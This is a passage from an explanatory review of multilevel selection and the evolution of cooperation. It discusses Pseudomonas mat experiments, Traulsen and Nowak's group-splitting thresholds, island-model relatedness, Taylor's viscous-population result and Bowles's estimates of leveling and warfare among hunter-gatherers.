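- Rainey and De Monte warned against explaining variation, heredity and reproduction in groups by assuming them. Michod answers that any group drawn from a varied population of cells will have these properties to some degree. The hard part is to explain how effects specific to the group strengthen them.
- Eric Libby and Rainey wrote that multilevel selection theory fails to explain the passage from type 1 to type 2. Michod again points to the germ-line modifier.
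- The philosopher Ellen Clarke warned of a chicken-and-egg problem, because traits such as germ lines would be both a cause and a result of selection on groups. She thought that the modifiers were present from the start. Michod answers that the gene's position is there but the modifier allele is not, and that it arises only after cooperators and defectors have reached their balance.

The answer to Clarke is right about the model. Michod concedes that a single gene for a whole germ line represents many steps, and a theory of the origin of germ lines would have to include those steps.

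Rainey and Kerr's own solution begins with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an undisturbed tube of broth, mutants arise that overproduce a glue, so their cells stay attached after dividing and form a mat across the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Producing the glue slows each cell's growth, but the mat can occupy the surface, which single cells can't. Cheats that make no glue then arise in the mat. They grow fast and still get the oxygen, but they weaken the mat, which eventually sinks.

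Cheats can also swim away, and further mutations can turn their descendants back into mat-builders. Rainey and Kerr therefore suggest that cheats were the first germ line. Mats would produce cheats and cheats would produce mats, so the explanation doesn't have to assume that groups can already reproduce. In an early experiment that forced bacteria to alternate between the two forms, two of twelve lines evolved the ability to switch at random, without a new mutation for each switch, after only four cycles.

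### The *Pseudomonas* experiments

In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Kerr and Rainey tested the idea over multiple generations of mats. Under one regime, each line had to pass through a mat phase, which resembled a body, and a cheat phase, which resembled a germ line. Under the other, the experimenters removed the cheats and started new mats from mat-builders. Both regimes selected for mats that lasted.

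To measure the groups' success, the experimenters let evolved mats compete with ancestral ones for one full mat generation and counted the offspring mats. To measure the cells' success, they counted the cells in each mat and tested how well the cells competed in broth for part of the cycle. Under the regime with a cheat phase, the evolved mats left more offspring than the ancestral ones, while the fitness of their cells declined. The experimenters reported decoupling under this regime but not under the one without cheats.

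Three of those four authors withdrew that interpretation in the 2022 paper by Bourrat and colleagues. Group fitness had been measured over a whole generation of mats and cell fitness within a single generation, so the two were not comparable. The proper test would have been to follow cells through several mat generations, but Bourrat and colleagues describe this as close to impossible in practice.

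The data are still informative about traits. Most of the 14 evolved lines had mats that lasted longer but contained fewer cells, as expected under a trade-off. In two lines, the mats lasted longer without losing cells. Both had evolved a genetic switch that depended on the DNA-repair gene *mutS* and moved them quickly and predictably between the two phases. Bourrat and colleagues tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate helped these lines acquire the rare mutations. Two lines out of 14 are weak evidence for a general marker of transitions, particularly as the authors picked them out after the fact and say that the field needs better statistical methods for doing so.

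Later work with the same bacterium suggests which conditions a life cycle needs. Rose and colleagues reported in 2020 that when cells from different lines mixed and competed during the dispersal phase, selection favoured fast cell growth at the expense of the mats. The mats did better when lines stayed separate in that phase. In 2025 Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Rainey reported that selection on whole lines had produced a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often, letting a line switch back and forth between forms. This supports the view that a group life cycle can begin with mutation and only later come under the control of the genome.

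### A life cycle that the environment provides

Andrew Black, Bourrat and Rainey went further in 2020 by having the environment impose the life cycle, which they call ecological scaffolding. Cells live in patches with limited food, and the survivors disperse to new patches at fixed intervals. The cells need no genes for forming groups or for reproducing as groups.

In the version that Bourrat and colleagues analyse, each patch starts with one cell and enough food for a million. Time is measured in average cell lifetimes, and cells disperse at time 30. Solving the equations shows why selection favours slower cell division. A line that divides at a rate of 1.8 while food is plentiful peaks at about time 17, then runs short of food and has only about 350 cells left to disperse. A line that divides at 1.4 is near its peak at time 30 and sends out about 45,000. The slower line would be outcompeted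 if the two shared a patch, but it founds far more patches.

Black and colleagues concluded that apparent decoupling is a difference between timescales. Cell growth falls over the short term and groups do better over the long term, but nothing is transferred between levels. The model can also produce something like a body. If one in a hundred new cells becomes a helper that stays behind and makes it easier for the others to disperse, a patch's dispersal success roughly quadruples under the published settings. Bourrat and colleagues count this as a broken trade-off, because the patch gains without its cells slowing their growth as much.

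Michod is not persuaded that the scaffolding model assumes less than his own. Its patches vary, reproduce and pass on their traits because they are samples of cells that already do so, and the model has two levels as well as two timescales. He is right on both points, but his model assumes the cycle, while in the scaffolding model the cycle continues because food runs out and cells scatter, as happens in many ponds and puddles. The scaffolding model is therefore a better candidate for the first step of a transition. But selection still has to build the cycle into the organisms themselves, or the groups will disappear when the patches do.

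### When a group is a unit of adaptation

Selection between groups can be strong without the groups becoming adapted as organisms are. In 2009 Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen asked when biologists can treat a group as an agent that maximises its own fitness, as they routinely treat an individual animal. By linking the mathematics of changing gene frequencies to that of optimisation, they found that this is justified only when there is no selection within the group, either because its members are clones or because something completely represses competition among them.

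The within-group term of the Price equation vanishes in two cases, when members are identical (F_ST = 1) or when sharing removes every fitness difference between them (τ = 1). Otherwise, members still have some interest in competing. In Frank's pasture model, a group with a relatedness of 0.9 still loses a tenth of its output to competition, so its members do not behave as they would if only the group's success counted.

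Taken strictly, the criterion excludes almost every real group, even a human body, because mutation makes some of its cells differ. As an ideal, it gives conflict mediators a clear role, which is to bring groups of non-clones closer to the second case. It does not measure how close a group has come, which Shelton and Michod wanted counterfactual fitness to do.

Michod wants a quantity that a transition itself maximises, and the heritability of group fitness is a better candidate than the one he suggests, the ratio of selection between groups to selection within them. Heritability rises in the run, but the ratio is 1 at equilibrium both before and after the modifier spreads, because the two terms of the Price equation balance at both equilibria. Heritability would reach 1 only if no cooperator's group ever released a defector, which is also when Gardner and Grafen's condition would hold.

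## How many groups, how large, and how much mixing can cooperation survive?

Michod's run assumes an unlimited number of groups and no movement of cells between them. Most natural populations meet neither condition. With few groups, chance can decide which one wins. When members move between groups, the groups become more alike, which weakens selection between them. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) combines the number of groups, their size and the movement between them into one condition for the spread of cooperation.

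### A model in which full groups split

The population has G groups of at most n members, and each member is either a cooperator or a defector. A cooperator gives up C and adds B to its group, but in this model the other members share all of B. The population changes in small steps.

1. One individual in the whole population reproduces. The higher an individual's payoff, the greater its chance of being the one.
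2. The offspring has its parent's type and stays in its parent's group.
3. If the group now has more than n members, a random member usually dies.
4. Occasionally the group splits in two instead. A group drawn at random from the whole population then dies out, so the number of groups stays at G.

In this model, only individuals reproduce according to payoff, but a group of cooperators grows faster than a group of defectors, so it fills up sooner and splits more often.

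Suppose a single cooperator appears among defectors. If cooperating had no effect on payoffs, each of the nG individuals would be equally likely to have descendants that eventually take over the population, so the cooperator's chance would be 1/(nG). Selection favours cooperation if the chance is higher than that. To calculate it, Traulsen and Nowak assume that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change the chance of reproducing only slightly, and that splits are so rare that every group has become all cooperators or all defectors before the next split.

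The cooperator's line then has to win two contests. It must first take over its own group, where the defectors do better. After that, its group must displace the other G − 1 groups, which split more slowly. With weak selection, the advantage in the second contest outweighs the handicap in the first if

**(G − 1)(B − C) > B + (n − 1)C**

With ten groups of ten, C = 1 and B = 3, the left side is 18 and the right side is 12, so selection favours cooperation. With only five groups the left side falls to 8 and cooperation fails. Rearranging gives B/C > 1 + n/(G − 2), and when there are many groups this is close to Traulsen and Nowak's simpler condition:

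**B/C > 1 + n/G**

They also let an offspring move to another group now and then. M, the number of migrants per group lifetime, is here the chance of migrating at each birth divided by the chance that a full group splits. The condition becomes

**B/C > 1 + M + n/G**

A defector that joins a group of cooperators takes over the group slightly more often than chance alone would predict, and a cooperator that joins a group of defectors does so slightly less often. One migrant per group lifetime raises the threshold by 1, as much as adding G members to every group would.

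Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the version of the condition that holds for any number of groups: B/C > 1 + (n + GM)/(G − 2 − M/n). The table compares it with the simple condition for groups of ten.

| Number of groups | Simple condition, no migrants | Full condition, no migrants | Simple condition, M = 1 | Full condition, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
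| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 11 | 5.3 | 15.4 |

The simple condition works well for a hundred groups but poorly for three, where the true threshold without migrants is 11 rather than 4.3. With two groups, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation, because a group of cooperators has only one rival to displace, too few to make up for the slim chance of such a group forming.

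Migration usually hurts cooperation in other models too. In *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, a 2012 study of groups that compete and exchange members, a rare gene for helping cannot spread when migration is high, but takes over the whole population when migration is low enough. The exception is *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2012), which describes a set of islands where cooperation can win or lose depending on how common it is at the start. Within a narrow range of migration rates, cooperative islands can convert islands that would otherwise have settled on defection. Migrants can help there because cooperation can persist on an island once it is common, which it never can in Traulsen and Nowak's model.

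### What mixing does to the variance between groups

The two groups used earlier to illustrate the Price equation had 80 and 20 per cent cooperators, and the overall share of cooperators rose from 50 to 52.9 per cent in one generation. If a random third of each group swaps places with a random third of the other before anyone reproduces, the groups have 60 and 40 per cent cooperators. The variance between them falls from 0.09 to 0.01, and the variance within them rises from 0.16 to 0.24.

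With B = 1 and C = 0.2 as before, the between-group term is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and the within-group term is −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048, which sum to −0.04. Counting offspring gives the same answer. Cooperators leave 132 offspring and defectors 148, the reverse of the unmixed case, so cooperators fall to 47.1 per cent of the population. Mixing has not changed the payoff rule, the initial number of cooperators (100) or the average fitness (1.4), but it has reduced F_ST from 0.36 to 0.04, below the 0.2 needed for cooperation.

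Much less mixing would have been enough to stop cooperators from increasing. If 13 members of each group had changed places, cooperators would have roughly held steady. Small exchanges also add up over generations. If only 5 per cent of each group changed places every generation, and nothing else altered the groups, F_ST would fall from 0.36 to 0.29, 0.24 and then 0.19, and cooperators would start to decline after the third exchange.

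In nature, something has to renew the differences between groups, and in small groups chance can renew them. Sewall Wright's island model balances chance against migration. It has many groups of n members, and in every generation each member has probability m of having come from elsewhere in the population. We can pick two members of a group at random, allowing the same one to be picked twice.

1. With probability 1/n they are the same individual.
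2. Otherwise, both were born in the group with probability (1 − m)². In that case they are on average as alike as two random members of the group one generation earlier.
3. At balance, then, F_ST = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − m)²·F_ST, and solving this gives

   **F_ST = 1/[n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²]**

This version is for organisms that carry one copy of each gene, and it is close to 1/(1 + 2nm) when m is small. F_ST therefore depends more on nm, the number of migrants per group, than on m, the fraction of the group that moves. The table uses groups of 100. Its last column is 1/F_ST, which B/C must exceed to satisfy the condition B·F_ST > C.

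| Migrants per group per generation | F_ST | Smallest B/C at which cooperation spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 19.8 |
| 100 (everyone moves) | 0.01 | 100 |

One migrant per generation in a group of 100 removes two-thirds of the variance between groups, and ten remove 95 per cent.

### Group selection or kin selection?

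The last column is close to 1 + 2nm, which has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's threshold when the number of groups is unlimited. Lehmann and colleagues explain why. They replaced the rare splits with a life cycle in which all adults reproduce at the same time and die, and their offspring form new groups, which compete for places in the next generation. They again obtained B/C > 1 + M + n/G, this time with M = 2nm. They expect the condition to hold for many life cycles as long as groups compete at random across the whole population.

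Lehmann and colleagues used the usual methods of kin selection to derive exactly the result of Traulsen and Nowak, who had described group selection as a distinctive process and doubted that those methods could produce it. In the model with rare splits, every group has become uniform by the time groups compete, so relatedness within a group is then 1. In the other life cycle, relatedness is about 1 − (n − 1)(1/G + 2m), which gives 0.73 for 100 groups (G) of ten (n) and a migration rate (m) of 1 per cent. Relatedness falls when migration rises. It also falls when there are fewer groups, because members of different groups are then more likely to share a recent ancestor.

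Lehmann and colleagues conclude that calling this a separate mechanism only causes confusion. Gardner goes further and thinks the long dispute between the two schools was largely over nothing. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, disagrees, arguing that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. The debate was still going in October 2026, when Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, examined the different research questions behind the theories. The dispute does not change the thresholds above. Lehmann and colleagues are clearly right about Traulsen and Nowak's model, where payoffs are additive and group-mates descend from a recent common ancestor. Van Veelen's objection is stronger when payoffs are not additive, as in his criticism of the linear Price equation.

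### When relatives compete for the same places

The last column of the island table assumes that a cooperative group can send its extra offspring out to displace members of other groups. This assumption matters more than any of the numbers. If most of those offspring stay at home and compete with one another, the group gains less, as in El Mouden and colleagues' models of policing. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) calculates how much this reduces the gain.

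In Taylor's model, n females breed on each patch. Each of their offspring moves to a distant patch with probability m and otherwise stays, then competes for one of the n breeding places on the patch where it ends up. With n = 10 and m = 0.1, the formula for F_ST gives a relatedness of 0.37 within a patch. Suppose that a female gives up C = 1 offspring so that the females on her patch, including herself, have B = 5 more offspring in total. Taylor counts every offspring the act affects, weighted by its relatedness to her.

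1. She loses one offspring of her own, which counts as −1.
2. The patch gains five offspring with an average relatedness of 0.37, which counts as +1.85.
3. The patch now has four extra offspring, of which 3.6 stay and take places from others. Nine-tenths of those they displace were also born there, with the same average relatedness of 0.37. This counts as −1.20.

The total is −0.35, so helping dies out. Without the third step it would have spread. In general, when Taylor substitutes the formula for relatedness into this sum, the migration rate drops out completely and the condition becomes

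**B/n > C**

A female's own share of the benefit has to exceed the fitness she gives up, so in groups of 100 the threshold is 100 in every row of the island table, the same as if the members were unrelated. Staying together makes neighbours more closely related but also makes relatives compete more, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin had found the same balance in a simulation of females on a grid. Taylor showed that the effects cancel for any patch size and migration rate, in both sexual and asexual organisms.

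He also found that the timing of help matters. Help given just before a population mixes can spread because the extra offspring then leave. Suppose that each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they disperse. Helping is still favored if B/n > C, even though the offspring interact in groups of kn and each helper gets back only B/(kn). With n = 10 and k = 5, offspring will help if B exceeds 10C, although each recovers only a fiftieth of B.

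According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule gives the correct answer in such cases if relatedness compares an individual's neighbours with its competitors. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* states that cooperation needs a difference between how local cooperation is and how local competition is. In Taylor's life cycle, the two are equally local. Lehmann and colleagues note that if some adults survive from one generation to the next, competition no longer fully cancels the benefit of helping, and helping can spread. Taylor's result therefore describes one extreme.

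In Traulsen and Nowak's model, when a group splits, the group that dies out may be anywhere in the population, so a cooperative group gets the full benefit of its success. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) examines what happens if groups compete mainly with groups nearby. A cooperative group then tends to have cooperative neighbours, which are harder to beat, and this can hinder cooperation significantly. *Super-additive cooperation* describes the extreme case, in which a winning group's offspring group competes with its own parent, so neither has an advantage and the benefit of cooperating disappears. Ancestral human groups probably didn't travel far to find new rivals, so the simple thresholds, which assume competition across the whole population, may make cooperation look easier to sustain in our species than it was.

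### The rules for splitting and dying out

The simple threshold depends on which groups die out and where. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) changes Traulsen and Nowak's model so that a group's extinction depends on how well the group does, and cooperation then withstands migration better. This is unsurprising, since payoffs now affect a group's fate in a second way.

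How a group splits matters when it still contains both cooperators and defectors. If a group of 200 with equal numbers of each divides at random into two halves, the halves typically end up only 3 or 4 percentage points away from 50 per cent cooperators, which leaves little variation for selection between groups to act on. If relatives leave together, the halves can differ much more. Traulsen and Nowak avoid the problem by assuming that splits are so rare that each group becomes uniform before it divides, but a large group can take a very long time to become uniform.

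Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, varied both how groups split and how they compete. Members of each group, about 100 on average, can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The groups form a ring, and each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its two neighbours, with its members' average cooperation as its strategy. Cooperation is therefore at a disadvantage both within and between groups, and it would vanish in a well-mixed population of groups.

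On the ring it can survive. Much depends on which event comes first:

- A group dies out, and the better-performing of its two neighbours splits to fill the gap. Clusters of cooperative groups can then expand at their edges.
- A group with a high payoff anywhere on the ring splits, and one of its halves replaces a neighbour. The best groups usually sit inside cooperative clusters, so cooperators mostly replace other cooperators.

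Cooperation reached higher levels when selection acted locally, among the neighbours of a randomly chosen group, than when it picked out the best or worst group on the whole ring. Local competition was harmful in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, where groups benefit directly from their own members' cooperation, but groups on the ring benefit from their neighbours' cooperation and cannot do well without cooperative neighbours. Ispolatov and colleagues also control how unequal the two halves of a split can be. Earlier work by the same three researchers had shown that doubling the randomness of the split quadruples the variance between the halves, as long as the randomness is small.

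### Unlimited numbers of very large groups

In 2014 Shishi Luo studied a population in which the number of groups and their size both grow without limit. Chance then plays no part, and one can follow the share of groups with each composition through time. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018) added payoffs from games, and Cooney and Mori (2021), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved how a broad class of such models behaves in the long run. Let u be the density of groups in which a share X of the members cooperate. It changes according to

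**∂u/∂t = ∂/∂X[X(1 − X)·g(X)·u] + λ·u·[P(X) − P̄]**

Here g(X) is a defector's advantage over a cooperator in such a group, P(X) is the group's average payoff, and P̄ is the average over all groups. The first term moves every group towards defection. The second makes groups with above-average payoffs more common. λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

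Everything then depends on the groups that are almost entirely cooperative, because they alone can replace the groups that slide towards defection. A number θ describes how scarce they are at the start. With θ = 1, one group in a hundred has fewer than 1 per cent defectors, and with θ = 2 it is one in ten thousand. Defectors multiply in these groups, which removes them from the almost entirely cooperative class at a rate of θ·g(1). Competition between groups adds to the class at a rate of λ[P(1) − P̄]. When the two rates balance,

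**P̄ = P(1) − (θ/λ)·g(1)**

If this is no higher than the payoff of a group of defectors, cooperation dies out. With the usual values B = 1 and C = 0.2, g is 0.2 and P(1) is 0.8.

| Strength of competition between groups (λ) | Average share of cooperators, θ = 1 | Average share of cooperators, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% |

The threshold is B/C > 1 + θ/λ, with θ/λ in place of Traulsen and Nowak's n/G. It relies on the strong assumption that the population contains groups arbitrarily close to full cooperation and that migration and mutation never bring defectors into them. In the two-group example, no group has more than 80 per cent cooperators, which amounts to an infinite θ, so cooperators eventually disappear however strongly the groups compete.

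### Strong competition between groups may not produce the best groups

More competition between groups brings the average payoff closer to P(1), the payoff of a group of pure cooperators, but never above it. This is a serious limit when a mixed group would do better. For example, if each extra cooperator adds less than the one before, with P(X) = 0.8X − 0.6X², a group does best with two-thirds cooperators. Its payoff is then about 0.27, compared with 0.2 for a group of pure cooperators. As λ, the strength of competition between groups, grows without limit, the average payoff approaches 0.2. The groups gather around one-third cooperators, which gives the same payoff as pure cooperation with half as many cooperators as the best mixture.

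Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, describe a "shadow of lower-level selection". Groups with the best mixture of cooperators and defectors keep losing cooperators, and their replacements have to come from groups closer to full cooperation, so the payoff of those more cooperative groups limits the payoff of the population as a whole.

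A similar problem arises when cooperators can differ in how much they contribute. In one of Cooney and colleagues' examples, a group does best when each member contributes 5, which gives each a payoff of 25. If λ and θ are both 1 and defectors contribute nothing, cooperators who contribute 5 die out because the temptation to defect against them is too great. Cooperators who contribute 2.5 survive, and the average payoff is 12.5, the highest that competition of that strength can achieve. A population can therefore do better when its cooperators contribute less than the amount that is best for a group.

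Conflict mediators within groups change these thresholds. When θ = 1 and λ = 0.5, competition between groups alone sustains cooperation only if B/C exceeds 3. In a single isolated group where cooperators recognise defectors half the time and refuse to help them, B/C must exceed 2. When both mechanisms operate, the threshold falls to 1.5. Limiting each member to three fixed neighbours can protect cooperators in an isolated group, but when groups compete and λ = 5, it raises the threshold slightly, from 1.2 to 1.26.

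Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, replaced the steady growth of successful groups with contests between pairs of groups. A copy of the winner replaces the loser, as in many models of warfare between human groups. In their simulations, the payoff of pure cooperators still appears to limit the average payoff, but their formula for this is a conjecture without a full proof.

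They prove a more hopeful result for games in which cooperators do better than defectors once cooperation is common in the group. If groups of pure cooperators are also the most likely to win contests, any competition between groups, however weak, eventually takes the whole population to full cooperation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had reached a similar conclusion about groups that settle into different stable customs. An enforcement rule strong enough to make defecting unprofitable among cooperators would create such a game. Competition between groups would then only have to spread the rule, not offset a loss of cooperators inside every group.

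## What does enforced sharing change in human groups?

Among the Ache of Paraguay, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, about three-quarters of the food a person finds on foraging trips goes to people other than the finder's spouse, parents and children. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, calls such practices reproductive leveling because they narrow the differences in how many offspring group members leave. Monogamy does the same by limiting how many children one man can father. These rules reduce what a defector gains, though they don't forbid defection.

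### How much sharing does cooperation need?

Suppose that a rule takes a fraction τ of everything each member obtains and divides it equally among the group. Only the within-group term changes, because a defector's advantage over a cooperator falls from C to (1 − τ)C. Cooperators then increase when

**(B − C)·F_ST > C·(1 − τ)·(1 − F_ST)**

When mixing left the two example groups with 60 and 40 per cent cooperators, F_ST fell to 0.04 and cooperators declined. With B = 1 and C = 0.2, the left side of the condition is 0.032 and the right side is 0.192 × (1 − τ), so cooperation spreads only if τ exceeds about 0.83. This threshold rises quickly as groups become more alike.

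| F_ST | Smallest τ at which cooperation spreads (B = 1, C = 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |

Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, treat sharing as a tax in the same way. Their text gives a simpler condition, F_ST > (1 − τ)C/B, which would put the threshold for the mixed groups at 0.8, but the payoffs they plot give 0.83. The simpler condition omits an effect of sharing, which also spreads each cooperator's loss over its group-mates, who are more likely than average to be cooperators.

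### Sharing rules that spread with cooperators

The condition takes the sharing rule as given. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz also asked whether sharing rules and cooperation could spread together from nothing, and simulated 20 groups of about 20 people. Cooperation was genetic and reduced its bearer's offspring by about a tenth. Each group also had two cultural institutions, the sharing tax and segmentation, whose levels could change by chance. Segmentation made cooperators more likely to interact with each other. Both institutions reduced the group's average payoff. Complete sharing, for example, took away half of what a fully cooperative group gained from cooperating.

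In each generation, a group had a one in four chance of entering a conflict. The group with the higher total payoff won, and the losers died. The winners' descendants took over the losers' site, kept the winners' institutions and split at random into two groups.

| Result | Neither institution allowed | Both institutions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cooperators | 6% | 52% |
| Group size at which cooperators fall below half | 8 | 22 |
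| Migration per generation at which they fall below half | 13% | 21% |
| Share of cooperators when the chance of conflict is 0.3 | Under 20% | Over 80% |
| Estimated disadvantage of cooperators within groups | 0.102 | 0.055 |

The institutions worked by halving the cooperators' disadvantage, while the ratio of between-group to within-group variance was almost the same in both cases, at 0.134 and 0.132. Sharing contributed less than segmentation, reducing the disadvantage to 0.080 on its own, compared with 0.063 for segmentation alone.

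The simulated groups also tended to lose their institutions once nearly everyone cooperated. The rules then brought little benefit but still lowered payoffs, so groups that kept them lost conflicts to groups without them. As sharing and segmentation declined, defectors multiplied, and cooperation often collapsed until the institutions arose again by chance.

### Putting numbers on early human groups

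Four years later, Bowles replaced the simulated values with estimates from recent hunter-gatherers. He assumed that every site was already full, so a group could grow only by taking land from another. Under this harsh form of the local competition in Taylor's model, cooperators benefit their group mainly by helping it survive conflicts.

Let κ be the chance per generation of a decisive conflict, in which the winning group doubles and the losing group disappears. Let h be how much the chance of winning rises between a group with no cooperators and a group of cooperators only. A group's expected size is then 1 − κ plus 2κ times its chance of winning, so cooperation can raise it by up to 2κh. In large groups, cooperators increase when

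**F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − τ)·C/(2κh)**

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| F_ST | 0.076 (range 0.007 to 0.170) | Median of 13 genetic estimates |
| τ | 0.66, or 0.33 as a cautious alternative | Food sharing in a few foraging societies |
| κ | 1/7 | Land won and lost in wars |
| h | 1 or 0.5 | No data |
| n | 32 | The breeding members of five bands of 19 people |

Putting these values into the full version of his condition, which allows for small groups, gives the largest share of its fitness that a cooperator can sacrifice.

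| Leveling (τ) | Largest sustainable cost, h = 0.5 | Largest sustainable cost, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.33 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.66 | 5.2% | 10% |

Sharing two-thirds of everything almost triples the largest fitness loss at which cooperation can still evolve, whatever the values of the other parameters. The sharing rate, τ, is therefore as important as the rate of war, but the evidence for its value is thin. It averaged 76 per cent across the five societies with suitable data, and Bowles lowered it to 66 per cent because researchers are more likely to measure sharing where people share a lot. These figures measure food, but a hunter who gives away most of his meat may still gain in reputation or marriage prospects, so τ for offspring could be far lower than τ for calories. Bowles acknowledges that the effects of most kinds of leveling can't be estimated.

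### How much war was there?

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) bases its argument on deaths in war. Bowles collected 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic estimates and found that war accounted for an average of 14 per cent of deaths, ranging from none at a site in Niger to 46 per cent at a burial ground in Nubia. This version of the model leaves out leveling, so it tests whether war alone could have been enough to affect the evolution of social behavior.

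His best case is Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where he had both genetic and mortality data for neighbouring foragers. The published costs assume h = 2. The last column shows them recalculated with the lower of his 2006 values.

| People | Share of deaths due to war | Largest sustainable cost, h = 2 | Largest sustainable cost, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
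| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

Because a group's chance of winning can't rise by more than 1, h = 2 can apply only to groups that are fairly evenly matched. Bowles defends this value by calculating that a group with 10 percentage points fewer cooperators than its opponent would then suffer only 1.5 times its opponent's deaths. That may be reasonable, but the choice of h affects the result as much as the disputed death rates do.

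Those rates are disputed. In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) studied 148 lethal events in 21 societies. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and almost two-thirds arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives. They concluded that war was a minor part of the violence. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg "Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands"*, Bowles (2013) replied that he had never claimed war was pervasive and had been answering a different question.

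He is right that the questions differ, but their findings still bear on his estimates. Archaeologists can't always tell a death in war from a murder within the group. If only a third of his 14 per cent were deaths in war, the rate would be close to that of the Anbara, and the largest sustainable cost would lie between 0.7 and 2.9 per cent. Counts from graves can also be too low, since many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Fewer than a third of the arrows that US Army surgeons recorded in the Indian Wars had struck bone.

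The rate of war matters less to the spread of fighting than the argument suggests. In Bowles's example, a fifth of the fighters die even when their group wins, while non-fighters survive. More frequent wars make fighting more dangerous, but they also increase the reward for belonging to a group of fighters, and the two effects cancel. With the Arnhem Land figures, fighting spreads if h is above about 0.6, however often wars occur. The death rate matters more for other kinds of cooperation, such as caring for the sick, which also reduces the helpers' fitness in peacetime. Food sharing can do little for a warrior who has died, though it may help his children.

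### How different were the groups?

Wright guessed that F_ST among human groups would be about 0.02, but most measured values are higher. Bowles and his co-authors cite an average migration rate of 22 per cent per generation in 13 societies. For a group of 32 people carrying two copies of each gene, the island formula gives a rough F_ST of between 0.03 and 0.04 at this rate, about half of Bowles's median. Part of the difference may come from how groups split. When a Yanomamo village in the Amazon divides, close relatives leave together, and one estimate attributes about two-thirds of the genetic differences among South American tribes to splits of this kind.

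Which groups are compared matters even more. The lowest F_ST, 0.007, comes from comparing camps of the !Kung within one ethnic group in southern Africa, while the highest comes from comparing settlements across several Siberian peoples. With τ = 0.66, h = 1 and large groups, the sustainable cost is 0.6 per cent at the lowest F_ST and 17 per cent at the highest. Bowles thinks most wars crossed ethnic boundaries, which favours the higher figures.

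*Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* cites Langergraber and colleagues' finding that genetic differences between groups are about as large in chimpanzees as in humans. If so, F_ST cannot explain why humans cooperate so much more. But F_ST estimates for chimpanzees vary. Bowles cites 0.102 for an eastern subspecies, while *Male-Mediated Gene Flow in Patrilocal Primates* reports between 0.016 and 0.028 for western chimpanzees.

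This objection refutes any theory that requires human groups to be unusually distinct, but not Bowles's. His estimate of how distinct groups are was already higher for chimpanzees than his median for humans, and he attributed the difference between the species largely to leveling. The comparison does, however, make his explanation depend more on leveling (τ).

### Who enforces the sharing?

In the simulations, everyone follows their group's sharing rule. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz justify this by assuming that each member does best by obeying the rule when others obey it, perhaps because cheats face ostracism. If so, someone must do the ostracising, which brings back the problem of second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others. According to Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd thought it fair to use leveling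 to explain why altruism is stable, but questioned whether it could explain how altruism began.

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) addressed whether enforcement itself is stable. The argument depends on the fact that cooperating lowers an individual's payoff whatever the others do, while punishing lowers it only when there is someone to punish. Suppose that cooperating lowers the payoff by 0.2 and punishing lowers it by 0.2 times the share of defectors in the group. If half the group defects, punishers do worse than other cooperators by 0.1. If 1 per cent defects, they do worse by 0.002, which is also the disadvantage a cooperator would have under a sharing rule with τ = 0.99. Weak competition between groups can then be enough to keep punishers in the population.

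In the simulations, cooperation without punishment lasted only in small groups, whereas punishment sustained it in much larger ones. But punishment is hard to start. A lone punisher among 99 defectors loses almost 0.2 in payoff by punishing, in addition to the 0.2 it loses by cooperating, and its group is still full of defectors.

Several researchers have tried to solve the problem of the first punishers:

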